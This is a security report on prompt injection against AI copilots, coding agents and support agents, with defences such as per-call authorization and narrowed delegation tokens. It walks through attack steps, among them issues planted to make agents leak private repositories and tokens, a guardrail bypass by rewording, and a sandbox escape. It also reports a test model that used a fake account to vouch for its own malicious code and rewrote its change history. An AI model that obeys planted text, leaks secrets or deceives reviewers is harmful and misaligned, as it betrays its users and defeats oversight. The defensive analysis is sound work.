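|---|---|---|
| States it as fact | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| Supports it with invented experts | 57–72% | 29–47% |
| Names the right answer and denies it | 62–77% | 31–44% |
| Presents it as a recent update | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Injects it directly, in the style of an instruction | 91–99% | 53–57% |

GPT-5.5, the newer model, resisted most of these better than GPT-5.2 did, but it remained vulnerable to false updates. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model cannot easily use what it already knows to reject a claim that the facts have changed. Such claims are even harder to reject when they concern company data, because sales figures, prices and policies change often and the model has usually never seen them.

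The percentages overstate how often a reader would be misled. The test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the wrong claim, even if it also gives the correct one, so Eve's failed attack would count as a success.

So it matters how often copilots give both versions. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 309 cases where the retrieved documents contradicted each other, based on questions from real business systems. The models recognised the conflict in 18.5% to 44.3% of cases, so in most cases they did worse than Copilot did with Eve's plain report. All 13 did better when their instructions said how to handle conflicts, but the study did not assign those instructions at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gain.

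Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested defences that operate after a false passage has entered the collection. One splits the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each and takes a vote. This cut the success rate of false updates to 6–40%, depending on the model and question set. Another has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge. With this defence, false updates still succeeded 4–8% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 52–77% of the time on the smaller GPT-5-mini.

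Both defences would probably work less well inside a company. A vote needs several independent documents with the right answer, and Alice may have written the only genuine report. The model also learned nothing in training about last quarter's jacket sales.

### Remedies for answers that call no tool

In *ConfusedPilot*, Mandy (2024) recommends limiting who can change the files a copilot uses, auditing those files, separating sensitive data and having people review important answers. Mandy's employer, Symmetry Systems, sells data-security tools, and its chief executive supervised the original research. The advice is sound, but a company can't stop most employees from writing documents, and human review works only if the reviewer can see what is wrong. Four more specific measures deal with that problem.

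**Showing authors and their roles.** Bob would read the false figures differently if the copilot showed "Eve, saleswoman" beside them. The copilot's software should add this label itself, because in both ConfusedPilot and EchoLeak the planted text caused the model to leave out its source. The software retrieves the passages, so it can list them all whatever the model writes. It can't as easily show which passage supports which claim. *EvidenT* (2026) notes that models in business systems often cite the right document for a statement that the document does not support.

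Names can mislead as well. Once Bob has pasted Eve's figures into his own plan, the list will show the sales director as their author. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents a method for finding the planted texts behind a wrong answer, but it requires the question and the wrong answer, so it can be used only after someone has noticed the mistake.

**Weighting sources by ownership.** A copilot can rank the sales department's official reports above individual employees' files. Microsoft (2026) introduced a feature of this kind in May 2026. Administrators can mark up to 100 SharePoint sites as authoritative, and Copilot then gives their content priority without changing permissions. According to Microsoft's instructions, search results can also carry the label "From your organization". Administrators can mark only whole sites, and a change can take up to 72 hours to appear.

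This would help Bob if Alice's report were on a marked site that Eve could not edit. If Eve can edit even one page there, the label marks her text as official too. Ranking also doesn't exclude unofficial files, so one can still supply the whole answer when the official sites have nothing on a subject.

Some systems instead learn a trust score for each source from its past behaviour. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that an honest new source starts with little history, while a trusted source keeps its high score after an attacker takes it over, until enough bad evidence accumulates. Scores based on ownership help with new sources, because a new finance report can inherit the finance department's standing, but they don't prevent a compromised source from keeping its high score.

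**Flagging conflicts.** A warning that two reports disagree would restore what Eve's added sentence removed. Results from Miao and colleagues suggest that designers should not rely on the model that writes the answer to flag the conflict. A separate check would also be less exposed to an instruction to ignore other files. But it can only compare passages that the search has found. If the shortlist holds five passages, five false ones could push out Alice's report.

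*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a system that checks for conflicts twice. When somebody uploads a file, the system can withhold passages that contradict the existing collection. When somebody asks a question, it only warns of a disagreement, because blocking the answer would be more disruptive. The upload check favours whoever uploads first. If Eve uploads her report before Alice does, the system can withhold Alice's true figures because they contradict Eve's.

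**Requiring an owner-approved source.** For a few important decisions, the company can name who must vouch for the facts. Closing a sales region, for example, might require figures from a report that Alice or the finance department has approved. The copilot would answer questions about regional sales only from approved reports, and would say so if there were none. In the earlier example, this cuts the number of people who could control the director's answer from 1,500 to the few who can approve a report, provided that any later edit cancels the approval.

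None of these studies tested such a rule, and it has drawbacks. Approved figures may be weeks old, and someone has to maintain the list of decisions and owners. An approver who relies on a copilot's summary to check a report can be misled the same way as Bob.

The rule also has to cover the facts behind a decision, because Bob asked Copilot how jackets were selling, not whether to close the region. A question about sales could lead to many decisions or none. To cover the cases that the copilot misses, the company can add a second check to the closure procedure, so that Bob cannot submit the request without attaching the approved report.

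## Coding agents: when the author of an issue borrows a maintainer's rights

A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands. The people who can steer a workplace copilot are mostly colleagues, but many software projects invite bug reports from anyone. Agents that read those reports often hold a token, a string of characters that lets the agent use somebody's rights on the service that hosts the code.

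### Who can write what in a software project

GitHub, the service involved in most of the known cases, keeps each project in a repository. Anyone with an account can usually report a bug in a public repository by opening an issue, and can propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. Only maintainers can merge that change. They also control the project's releases and its secrets, such as the tokens used to publish new versions.

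| Who | What they can write | When a coding agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account | Issues, comments and proposed changes | When it sorts issues, answers questions or reviews a pull request |
| Contributors | Code, README files and instruction files for agents, once a maintainer merges them | When it works on the project |
| Maintainers | All of these, plus the settings that start agents automatically | On every run |

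An agent on a developer's computer usually uses the developer's token, which may give it access to every repository the developer can open, including private ones. An agent in a project's build system uses a token for that project and sometimes has access to the project's secrets too.

### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs, in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), demonstrated the problem with GitHub's official connector for agents. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. The attack had five steps:

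1. A user has a public repository containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. They connect the Claude Desktop app to GitHub with access to all of them.
2. The attacker opens an issue on the game. It complains that the game's author deserves more recognition, and asks the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.
3. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
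4. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, follows the issue and reads the private repositories.
5. The agent puts what it found into a pull request on the game, where anyone can read it.

The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs used demonstration repositories, so this was not a real theft. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

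The connector worked correctly, because the user's token allowed every request. Invariant Labs therefore concludes that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the connector. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the problem to one agent having access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

Invariant Labs recommends a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits each session to one repository. Once the agent has opened the game's repository, any call to a private repository fails. The rule would have stopped this attack regardless of the issue's text. But it stops a developer from tracing a bug across two repositories in one session, and it doesn't protect secrets in the repository where the agent started.

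GitHub (2025) later began scanning the connector's calls on public repositories for credentials. This blocks a common way of stealing tokens, but the scan would probably have allowed this pull request because a salary isn't a credential.

In July 2026, *GitLost* (Levi) showed that the same kind of leak could happen without a user. Levi tested GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which an agent carries out automated tasks that an organisation describes in plain language. The test agent could read the organisation's public and private repositories and post comments. Levi opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned the issue to someone, the agent started, fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request to include "Additionally".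 This was also a demonstration, on repositories belonging to Levi's employer, the security company Noma. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a similar weakness in another Microsoft service for developers, where hidden text can make an agent use a developer's permissions.

### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and release software. On GitHub, these jobs belong to workflows, which can start, for example, when someone opens an issue or merges code, or at a set time each night. Each job runs on a temporary machine with a token for the repository and any secrets the maintainers have given it. Maintainers have added agents to these workflows to label issues, answer questions and review pull requests.

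Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, showed how such an agent could leak secrets. Daelman tested a copy of a workflow from the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The workflow inserted the title and text of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The agent could view, edit and comment on issues, and it had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Daelman submitted an issue that reported a broken login button and then imitated the project's own instructions to the agent. The agent replaced the text of the issue with the Gemini key and the GitHub token.

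The developers had passed the issue to the prompt through environment variables, which prevent the computer from running a title as a command, but the model still followed the instructions in the title. Limiting the agent's write access to issues gave little protection, because anyone can read an issue on a public project.

Daelman worked in a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for this fault, says the same pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it does not name them and had confirmed a working attack on only some of the workflows.

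Anthropic and OpenAI both offer ready-made components, called actions, for running their coding agents in GitHub workflows. By default, only people with write access to the repository can start them, but maintainers can change one setting to let anyone do so. Daelman found that when maintainers had done this with Anthropic's Claude Code action, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged token. This was true even if the workflow left the issue's text out of the prompt, because the agent would fetch it itself.

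### The Cline compromise

Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installations, used that setting. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues and could run any command on the build machine. According to Cline's own post-mortem (2026), the workflow's token could only read the code and write to issues. Khan, in *Clinejection*, found a route from there to the product's releases:

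1. An issue title tells the agent to install a helper package before it continues. Installing the package runs the attacker's script.
2. The script fills the project's cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the genuine entries. The cache keeps downloaded components so that later builds run faster, and the issue workflow shared it with the nightly release workflow.
3. The script saves altered components under the names that the nightly release workflow will look for.
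4. That night, the release workflow loads the altered components and runs the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

The cache connected the issue agent to the release workflow, though neither had permission to control the other. Cline required a maintainer to approve each production release, but the tokens for nightly releases could also publish production versions, so anyone who stole one could bypass that approval.

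Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but someone else had already found the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used public archives to recover a hostile issue from 28 January. Its title closely followed tests that Khan had run in a public copy of the project.

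Cline then tried to replace its tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February somebody used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* cites about 90,000 downloads a week for the package, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours if downloads were evenly spread.

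This was a real but mild compromise. People received software they had not asked for, but OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware, but Bargury thinks they were probably a bug hunter proving a point.

The evidence linking the January issue to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. Khan saw nightly builds fail between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a known cache-poisoning tool, but could not tell how the attacker had got in.

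According to StepSecurity, legitimate releases carried a signed record linking the package to its source code and build pipeline, but someone had published the bad version, 2.3.0, by hand without one. The missing record gave users one way to spot it. Cline had a safer way to publish but had left the old token valid.

To fix the problem, Cline removed the issue agent, stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows and replaced the tokens. In June 2026 GitHub also changed the platform. A workflow can no longer write to the main branch's cache if it runs in that branch's context and an outsider can trigger it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Cline's issue workflow met both conditions, so the third step of the attack would now fail by default.

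### Later flaws in the agents' own components

Cline's maintainers had chosen a dangerous setting, but the ready-made actions also had faults. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how one issue could compromise repositories that used Anthropic's Claude Code action. *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* (The Next Web) reports that the issue led the agent to copy credentials from its environment into the issue. The attacker could exchange them for a token with write access to the project's code, issues and workflows. Anthropic's repository for the action ran the same workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it.

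Anthropic fixed the central flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January 2026 and made further changes through the spring. RyotaK's attack was a demonstration, but according to the post, attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations. In June, Microsoft (2026) also reported that the action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

In November 2026 the security company Depi described how someone might use an issue to reach the official release of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, explains that a workflow on the Codex repository passed each new issue to an agent that anyone could start. In Depi's tests, the agent ran commands, escaped its sandbox and read two tokens from the memory of the process that controlled the job. The workflow had kept the tokens out of the agent's environment,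 but they were on the same machine.

Depi did not publish a malicious version of Codex, and the full attack may not have worked. The sandbox escape used a looser setting than OpenAI's public workflow did, and GitHub had already restricted the cache that the next step needed. OpenAI has since replaced the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands.

### How delegated and stored text gains rank

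Coding agents have a further weakness in the harness, the software that runs the agent loop. The harness gives the developer's instructions system rank, the user's requests user rank, and whatever the agent reads through its tools tool rank. Developers train models to be most sceptical of text at tool rank. Rank affects how readily the model follows a text, not what the account has permission to do.

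*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses can raise the rank of untrusted text. When an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, another run of a model with its own context, the harness presents the task as a message from the user. If the task came from a README file written by a stranger, the stranger's words now have user rank. The same can happen when an agent saves a goal or schedules a task, because the harness later sends the saved text as a user message. Installing a skill, a reusable set of instructions, can raise its description to system rank.

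In one test, Codex running GPT-5.5 read a file with instructions to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. It identified the danger and refused. When the file instead led Codex to delegate the job to a subagent, the subagent started the server. Codex's automatic reviewer, a model that checks proposed actions, rated this action high risk but approved it because it mistook the delegated message for the user's consent.

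He et al. tried 13 harmful objectives on six harnesses, with up to ten attempts at each. The table compares the best of three existing attacks at tool rank with attacks that used delegation. No reviewer was active in these runs.

| Harness | Objectives achieved at tool rank | Objectives achieved by delegation | Success per delegation attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 32% |
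| Codex | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 62% |
| Qwen Code | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 62% |
| Kimi | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 65% |
| OpenCode | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 73% |

Three of the harnesses offer automatic review. It blocked every attack at tool rank, but delegation still achieved all 13 objectives on each.

Higher rank may not explain the whole difference. The subagent also lacked the main agent's context, including any reasoning that the script was suspicious, and He and colleagues adapted the wording for Claude Code, which was more resistant to direct requests to delegate. Still, the reviewer's mistake shows why a harness needs to record where a delegated task came from. Without that record, a check for the user's approval can accept a stranger's text as proof of approval.

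Harnesses give some repository files a high rank. Codex loads AGENTS.md at user rank, and some other harnesses load it at system rank, so a contributor who gets a change to that file merged can influence later sessions. A pull request could even supply settings for the agent that would review it. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that Anthropic fixed this in its action by restoring the project's own settings before the agent starts.

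### Limiting the token

A read-only token stops an agent from changing code, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking secrets. In GitLost, the agent needed only permission to read private files and post a comment. An agent that answers public issues should therefore hold a token limited to the repository where those issues are filed, and its environment should contain no other secrets.

The agent can also reach things that its token's permissions don't cover. Cline's agent reached the release workflow through a cache, and the Codex agent in Depi's tests found tokens in memory. *GitInject* (2026) argues that simulated tests miss such details, because the result depends on the real sandbox, network rules, stored credentials and token permissions. Maintainers can learn more by testing a copy of the real pipeline with dummy secrets, as Daelman did.

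### Separating the reader from the writer

OpenAI's fix for the Codex workflow suggests a stronger design. One job gives the issue to a model with no tools or secrets. A separate job uses ordinary code to act on the model's answer. If that code accepts only labels from a fixed list of 20, the worst result of a hostile issue is a wrong label.

The protection depends on how little the second job accepts. If it runs the model's answer as a command, the attacker regains control. The jobs also need separate machines, and the privileged job must not load a cache that the other job can write. Cline already had separate workflows for issues and releases, but the shared cache connected them. According to its changelog, GitHub now lets maintainers set cache access for each workflow or job. Khan also recommends publishing nightly versions under a different name with their own credentials, so that a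 stolen nightly token can't publish a production release.

This design suits labelling better than programming, because an agent that fixes a reported bug has to turn a stranger's description into code, and no fixed list can contain every possible fix. The first job can still write the change without access to secrets and pass it to another job that opens a pull request. The attacker may influence the code, but someone has to merge it before it enters the product.

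### Starting agents only for trusted people

Restricting who can start an agent stops a stranger from attacking at will. It would have blocked the attack on Cline, whose workflow started for anyone who opened an issue. But new reports then have to wait until a maintainer starts the agent, which removes much of the benefit of sorting them automatically.

The restriction also checks who starts the agent rather than who wrote the issue. A trusted maintainer may start the agent on an issue that a stranger wrote, as the user did in the MCP case. In GitLost, an automation assigned the issue, which was enough to start the agent.

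Some systems check both who starts the agent and whose text it reads, but these checks are easy to get wrong. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a version of Anthropic's action that could start when someone labelled an issue. The action checked that this person had write permission and excluded comments added after the trigger. But it tied the two checks to different events, which let someone with the triage role, who can manage issues but not change the code, insert text. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* also reports ways around some trigger restrictions. Such restrictions help reduce the number of attackers, but the agent should still have only the rights that would be safe to give the least trusted author it reads.

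### Reviewing merges

Human review is usually the last check before an agent's code enters a project, but it comes too late for some attacks. In the MCP case, the private data became public when the agent opened the pull request, before anyone had decided whether to merge it.

A pipeline can also run proposed code before a person has reviewed it. GitHub (2026) warns about workflows that load a stranger's pull request with access to the main project's token and secrets. Since June 2026, the standard component for loading code has blocked common forms of this mistake.

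When an agent does wait for review, the reviewer sees the proposed code but may not see which issue or web page shaped it. The pull request may carry a colleague's name even if someone else's text shaped the code. Linking each agent's pull request to everything the agent read would help, though a reviewer can still miss a subtle flaw in a large change.

Attackers can also put pressure on reviewers. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a test in which the model spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real project. When its contribution was challenged, the model used a fake second account to vouch for itself and rewrote the history of its changes. The challenge suggests that review was working, but a project that counts supportive comments from unknown accounts could have accepted the code. Only approvals from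 named maintainers should count, and any further change to the code should cancel them.

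## Workflow automation and support agents: when a ticket triggers a privileged action

Companies also use agents for routine work such as support tickets, refunds and supplier invoices. Like Cline's issue agent, many start when a record arrives, but they work in business systems, where they may make a payment, reset a password or change a customer's file.

Workflow and support agents usually run with no user present. Someone who asks a copilot a question may notice a strange answer, but an automated agent starts when a ticket arrives, so the ticket's author decides both when the agent runs and what it reads. The agent often uses one service account for everybody's tickets, and if it handles 30 kinds of request, that account needs the rights for all 30 even when a ticket concerns only one. The agent's output often goes to another agent with different rights. A refund agent, for example, may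 read "the customer is owed $300" in another agent's summary, with no sign that the customer supplied the figure.

### Running on the builder's credentials

Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains how Copilot Studio starts an agent without a user. When an event occurs, such as a new file or a changed database row, Copilot Studio sends the agent a payload as a message. The payload contains data about the event and can include instructions from the builder. For a changed row, the default message includes an instruction to use the row's content. Anyone who can edit the row can therefore write part of the message that starts the agent.

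Microsoft's event triggers, and every action that requires a login during an unattended run, must use the builder's credentials. One of Microsoft's examples is an agent that reads incoming emails and adds rows to a database. Anyone who can email that mailbox can influence what the agent writes to the database under the builder's account. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, before publishing, builders see a warning that users of the agent may reach systems they shouldn't. A builder could easily overlook people who never use the agent but can send it an email.

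Colleagues can share OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT or Slack. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, each person can log in with their own account, or the agent can use a shared connection. In Slack, every connection must be shared because, as OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains, Slack cannot pause a run while each person logs in. OpenAI recommends a service account for shared connections and warns that if builders connect their own accounts, other people may read data or act "as the creator". Actions that write to an app need approval by default, but that doesn't stop a colleague from reading the builder's files through the agent.

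In ServiceNow, elevated rights can pass down a chain of agents. Before an agent runs, ServiceNow checks whether the identity that the previous component ran under may invoke it, and that identity may not be the person who started the chain. For example, an employee with no payroll rights could start a workflow open to all staff, which then calls an agent that only payroll staff may invoke. If the workflow runs under an identity with payroll rights, the call passes this check.

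| The workflow runs as | Identity checked at the payroll agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic user | The employee | Refused |
| AI user with the payroll role | The AI user | Allowed |

Any later agent set to "Dynamic user" would then inherit the AI user's roles as well. ServiceNow also offers role masking, which limits an agent to the invoker's roles that are on an approved list. Role masking doesn't apply to agents that run as an AI user, although those are the ones builders set up to have more rights than the person asking.

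Unattended runs also leave less evidence of who caused them. According to Workday's *Agent Security*, when an event or schedule starts an agent, the log records only the agent. An investigator then has to find the record that started the run and work out who wrote it.

### The Instagram account takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. Meta had introduced the assistant in March, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. People locked out of their accounts could ask it for a password reset link. The attackers named someone else's account and gave their own email address.

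Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the cause as a bug in a separate part of the code. The system did not properly check that the address matched the one on file, so it sent the link to the attacker. The attacker could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach began on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May, and that it affected 20,225 people. That averages about 460 accounts a day. SecurityWeek reports that the true number may be lower because Meta's count can include owners who reset their own passwords. The accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

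Meta wrote in its letter that it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it found the attack. The Next Web reports that more users lost access two days later and that hackers claimed the method still worked. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta was also checking its other chatbots for the same fault.

The attackers didn't need prompt injection, because the assistant was supposed to send reset links to people who asked for them. Meta says the tool "worked properly". Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that a human support worker might have become suspicious and refused, and that companies often rely on such judgement without writing it into software. A more cautious model might also have refused some of the requests. But an honest owner who has changed email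 address would ask for the same thing in the same words, so the model can't tell from the conversation alone who owns the account.

Stack Overflow suggests refusing the change unless the login session belongs to the account's owner. That would work for most support requests but not for account recovery, because a locked-out owner has no session. Meta's planned fix suits recovery better. Before any reset, the system will compare the email address with the information already on the account. Owners who have also lost access to the mailbox on file will need another way to prove who they are.

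### Agents that recruit other agents

Whereas the Meta attackers dealt with the agent directly, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described in November 2025 how someone could reach a powerful ServiceNow agent through a weaker one. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find and call each other even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. This requires a model that supports the feature, agents on the same team, and a setting that makes each agent discoverable. At the time of the test, the defaults met all three conditions, because agents published to the same channel automatically joined one team and became discoverable.

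Costello's attack had four steps:

1. A user who could create tickets but not read other people's wrote a new ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.
2. An administrator set an agent that reads and summarises incidents to work on the ticket.
3. ServiceNow's software brought in a second agent, which could read and edit records.
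4. The second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights because of the "Dynamic user" setting, which ServiceNow recommends. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and sent data out by email.

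Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain defaults. ServiceNow confirmed that it had intended the behaviour and clarified its documentation. The attack was a demonstration with no reported success rate, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such behaviour. The demonstration still shows that an agent's list of tools can understate what it can do. When an organisation maps its paths to privileged actions, it should treat each team of discoverable agents as one agent with all the team's tools.

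Costello recommends dividing agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that edits them. He also recommends supervised mode, in which a person approves each sensitive action. Administrators should check whether anyone has turned on the system property that makes any agent with at least one autonomous tool run all its tools without approval. Role masking would only partly help. A mask without the administrator role should stop an agent from granting that role, but the record-editing agent needs access to tickets for its normal work, so it could still copy them.

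### Exposing a tool is not authorising a call

In both cases the software allowed a kind of action without checking the details. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has, while per-call authorization determines whether a specific call, with its argument values, may go ahead for this principal in this session. Capability gating can give an agent a refund tool, but only per-call authorization can reject a refund to an attacker's account.

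Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three widely used frameworks to see what happens after a model proposes a tool call. All three limit which tools the model can call, but none checks by default whether the values in the call are authorised.

| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right form | Rules about values, and any human approval |
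| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | Rules about values, and any human approval |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the action is on a fixed list and within the limits of the Stripe key | Rules about amounts, customers and redirect addresses |

Developers can attach callbacks to LangChain that observe each tool call, but these don't reliably block calls. LlamaIndex treats a request for an unknown tool as an ordinary mistake and reports it to the model rather than raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies, within the limits of the API key.

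The audit covers particular versions of the code and excludes Stripe's remote server, which may apply further checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the gaps vulnerabilities, because the frameworks leave authorization to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi independently found no built-in authorization in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. They ran an attack through LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two.

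### How often models attempt the call

These gaps matter only if models propose calls that they shouldn't. Mellafe Zuvic also reports testing 27 models with planted text that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189. These were attempts in a sandbox, so the rates show how often a company would depend on another control to stop the action.

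The difference is large, but it has no paired confidence interval, so it is unclear how much of it depends on which models are in each group. Rates also vary widely within the groups. Two of the cheaper models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, attempted the action in every trial. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did and GLM-5.2 did in 8.7% of trials, but others had high rates. One researcher wrote all the scenarios, and each had a single turn. Mellafe Zuvic infers that companies would choose the cheaper models for high-volume work such as support, but gives no evidence of which models any company runs.

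The effect of wording is better supported, because paired tests compared a crude injection with one that fitted the task. With the fitted injection, the rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large, from 0% to 57.1% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7. The confidence intervals for these increases all exclude zero. For Latam-GPT, a model built for Latin America, the rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%, though the test setup may explain some of the drop. A company that tests its support agent only with crude attacks could badly underestimate the risk.

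### One payout call through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks every call between the model and its tools. It follows rules written by the operator, and no model takes part in the decision. In the main demonstration, an agent can change the account that receives a merchant's payouts. The model proposes changing it to "acct_ATTACKER_999", but the operator's rules allow only "acct_MERCHANT_001". ScopeGate applies five checks in order:

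1. **Scope.** The rules must list the tool. They list this one, so the call continues.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have an allowed value. The attacker's account isn't on the list, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** For a payment or refund, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set limit. If the call had named the merchant's account, it would have skipped this check because it has no amount.
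4. **Idempotency.** Where the rules require it, the surrounding software must supply a unique key, which limits repeats of the same action. A call without one fails.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

When LangChain handled the same call in its normal way, it changed the account in a simulated payment system.

The third check is strict because of an earlier bug. The prototype refused a refund only if the amount exceeded the limit. Any such comparison with NaN, a special value that means "not a number", is false, so a refund of NaN passed. ScopeGate now refuses a refund unless it can confirm that the amount is in range.

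In the final tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed attacks, which included invisible characters, look-alike letters and values of the wrong type. An attacking model then had 40 attempts and was told the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Of the other attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate calls.

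These results are not very surprising, because a list with one permitted account must reject every other account if the code works. The attacks mainly tested for programming errors, and zero failures in so few attempts doesn't mean the true failure rate is zero. Ten legitimate calls that fit the rules are also weak evidence of how the rules would work at a real company, where suppliers regularly change banks and new ones arrive.

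Somebody has to update the list when that happens, and the protection could fail at that step. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the rules come from a model's output, even indirectly. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and updates the list of approved accounts, and a second agent pays invoices using that list. An attacker who emails new bank details to the first agent can get a payment past the second agent's checks.

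Commercial products already offer some of this control. In OpenAI's workspace agents, builders can limit an email action to addresses at one domain, or a reading action to one document. They describe the limit in ordinary language, a model turns it into a rule, and they review the rule before it takes effect. Strictly interpreted, Mellafe Zuvic's requirement doesn't allow this process, but the danger is smaller than in the supplier example as long as the model sees only the builder's description and the builder reads the rule carefully.

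### Permitted values chosen for bad reasons

Checks on a tool call's values can't detect a permitted value that the model chose for a bad reason. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $200 to the card used for the purchase. A customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, and the agent refunds $200. The call passes because the tool, card and amount are all permitted. ScopeGate's limit applies to each call, and each ticket is a separate request, so 500 such tickets would cost the shop $100,000. A daily limit would reduce the loss, but the agent would still be relying on the word of the customer who receives the money.

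The same problem arises when a list has many permitted values. If a company has 3,000 approved suppliers, a forged note in a ticket might lead the agent to pay the wrong one. ScopeGate would allow the payment because that supplier is also on the list.

Sometimes each value is acceptable but the combination isn't. ScopeGate's published algorithm compares each argument with a separate list for that argument. In the Meta case, a list of all registered email addresses would have included any address an attacker had used to register their own account. A useful check has to look up the address for the particular account, as Meta now plans to do. A developer could add this to ScopeGate by having trusted code build a new list for each request.

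A series of permitted calls can also do harm. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token for reading documents and sending email also lets an agent email a confidential document to an outsider. Restricting recipients would prevent that, but the agent could still send a misleading email to a permitted recipient.

### Chains of delegation

When one agent hands work to another, the second agent needs some authority. The simplest way to provide it is to pass on the first agent's credential, which gives the second agent rights it may not need. MCP limits each token to one server but, according to Dantuluri and Sundi, does not reduce the authority at each hand-off between agents.

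Newer designs build this reduction into the token. In *AIP* (2026), the person or system that starts the task signs a first block that sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-offs. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the next agent and the purpose. It can keep or narrow the permissions it received, but a token that widens them fails verification. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also checks every link in the delegation chain for revocation, so revoking one agent's token disables every token derived from it.

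Narrower tokens would have limited the ServiceNow attack. If the administrator's request had produced a token that allowed only reading one ticket and setting its category, the first agent could not have passed on the right to read a different ticket. The attacker could still have caused the ticket to be miscategorized.

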